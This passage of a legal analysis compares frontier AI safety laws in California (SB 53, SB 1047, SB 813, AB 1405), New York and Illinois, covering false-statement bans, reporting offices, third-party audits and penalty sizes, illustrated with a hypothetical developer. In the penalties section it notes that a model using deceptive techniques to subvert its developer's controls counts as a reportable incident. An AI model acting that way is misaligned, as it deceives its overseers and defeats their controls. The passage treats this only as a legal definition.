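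A developer can avoid some state duties by declaring that it will follow federal rules instead, regardless of how dangerous its model is. The state must first have designated the federal law or guidance document as at least equivalent to state law on incident reporting. A developer that then fails to follow the federal rules violates the state law. Illinois extends this option to its whole act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent outside audits.

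### False statements without perjury

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. SB 1047's enrolled text had prohibited false statements about protocols only if they already violated another law, so the later ban fills the gap left when the drafters removed the perjury clause.

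The ban is in some ways broader than perjury. It covers statements made anywhere, even in a press interview, and the state need not prove that the speaker knew they were false. It exempts only statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Larkmoor's technology chief, who signed an inaccurate report because a faulty script had dropped three failed tests, would probably meet both conditions. If he had declared the company compliant without reading anything, he might have been sincere, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. Under SB 1047's enrolled text, the same carelessness would have carried little risk.

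SB 53's penalties are milder because only the company can be fined and no one can be jailed under it. The law leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a prosecutor could still try to use California's law against offering false documents to a public office to charge an officer who knowingly lied in a filing.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the main penalty section in all three laws covers only large ones, so the ban has no penalty of its own for smaller companies. If Larkmoor had earned $400 million instead of $600 million, it could have lied about its power grid test without risking the $1 million penalty. In California, the Attorney General might still have used the unfair competition law, which has much smaller penalties.

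### Who receives the filings

California did not revive the Frontier Model Division. It gave the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, and left lawsuits to the Attorney General. The Office must review reports of serious safety incidents and, from January 2027, publish anonymised information about them each year, a duty the drafters had given the Division and then dropped in August 2024. State agencies' power over the thresholds shrank further. The Department of Technology, which was originally going to house the Division, must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

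New York's new office is much closer to the Division. It reports to the Superintendent of Financial Services and exists to implement the act. Large frontier developers pay for it in proportional shares, as they would have paid for the Division through fees. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. It could arguably use this power to ask for an officer's certification if it concluded that it needed one.

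Unlike the Division, the New York office can fine a developer without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it may charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This resembles a licence, but the act does not expressly let the office refuse a complete statement. Illinois has the same rule, fee and daily fine, but its existing emergency management agency administers them.

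The Division's supporters might still complain that all three laws require the state to review incident reports, but none expressly requires anyone to review the more useful quarterly summaries. A company that has not assessed its internal use may also have nothing to send, because its duty is to send "any assessment." SB 53 does at least exempt the summaries from public records requests, which SB 1047 did not do for its officers' statements.

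### Outside audits

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The committee presented the amendments as implementing the Working Group's advice, and set a 2030 start date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Instead of audits, the enacted law requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved with each model. New York's final act also omits an audit requirement found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

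Only Illinois made audits compulsory. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. As in SB 1047's July 2024 text, the report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a redacted copy and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, as the enrolled bill also required.

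Illinois dealt more carefully with the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules stop Larkmoor from paying a bonus for a clean report, though it could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. But SB 1047 would have had a state agency write binding rules for audits, and it would have fined auditors who lied. Illinois instead refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and its penalties cover developers but not auditors.

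The act is unclear about how much of the report the state can read. The developer must give the agency and the Attorney General access on request, but "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copy held by either of them from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state might obtain one. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to the unredacted report.

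### Penalties before harm, with a lower cap

SB 53 does penalise violations that have harmed nobody. Section 22757.15, in the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four grounds on which the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
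- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

None of these requires injury, damage or an imminent risk. An unreported incident will usually have involved some harm, because most of the listed incidents do, but the penalty is for failing to report it. A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls counts as an incident even without injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

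Enforcement before harm therefore returned a year after the drafters of SB 1047 had removed most of it, but with much smaller penalties. Under the July 2024 text, Larkmoor could have owed $15 million for skipping its protocol. Under SB 53, it could owe at most $1 million for failing to publish a framework, about 0.7 percent of its spending on computing. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a harmless one would probably cost less than the maximum.

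Under the earlier assumptions that the protocol costs $5 million and Larkmoor has an even chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000. Compliance would pay for itself only if a court counted at least ten violations and imposed the full penalty for each. In New York and Illinois, where later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, four would be enough. The statutes give no rule for counting violations, and a missing framework might count as only two, one for the missing document and one for a transparency report that could not summarise assessments under it.

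The low penalty cap matters less than this calculation suggests, because the large companies already had frameworks. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had adopted and published them voluntarily, and criticized only the inconsistent reporting. For these companies, the extra cost of complying is small, and the law mainly makes it harder to quietly abandon or ignore a framework. The cap would be a weaker deterrent for a newcomer that had never had a framework.

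The grounds for penalties resemble those Anthropic asked for in July 2024. SB 53 penalises two of the three failings Anthropic wanted penalised: lacking or ignoring a protocol, and making false statements about one. None of the three laws penalises the third, creating an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had requested, while New York and Illinois kept SB 1047's 72 hours.

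SB 1047's enrolled text allowed injunctions for any violation, whereas SB 53 mentions them only in its protections for employees who report dangers. If Larkmoor refused to write a framework, the Attorney General could seek $1 million under SB 53 but would probably need the unfair competition law to get a court order requiring one.

As of October 2026, California's penalties were in force, but those in the New York and Illinois acts were not. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists no changes to the California section since it was enacted.

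### Outside verifiers in California

Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026, both on outside checks of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) date both laws to 9 September.

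SB 813 is the closest later equivalent of SB 1047's early, voluntary scheme for accrediting third parties. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, it is also a voluntary framework, effective on 1 January, under which the Government Operations Agency oversees "independent verification organizations". A 2026 draft, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, defined these organisations as auditors the agency had designated as having demonstrated expertise. The law does not bring back the compulsory certificate of June 2024.

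The bill also lost a proposed regulator before it reached the Governor. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The enacted bill's title no longer mentions a commission, and McNerney's office says the existing agency is in charge. The drafters of SB 1047 made a similar change in 2024, when they moved the Division's work to that agency.

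AB 1405 addresses who is fit to be an auditor, a question SB 1047 left to regulations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version under which auditors would have enrolled with the Government Operations Agency and met minimum standards when auditing under any state statute. SB 53 requires no audits, so the registry may matter to frontier developers mainly as a place to find an auditor for the audit that Illinois will require in 2028.

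An early version of SB 813 more closely resembled SB 1047's safety determination. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes outside bodies that could have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. As in the February 2024 version of SB 1047, a finding about a model would have given its developer a legal advantage. But an outside body would have made the finding, and the advantage would have been protection in court rather than exemption from duties. McNerney's office does not list any such protection among the enacted law's provisions.
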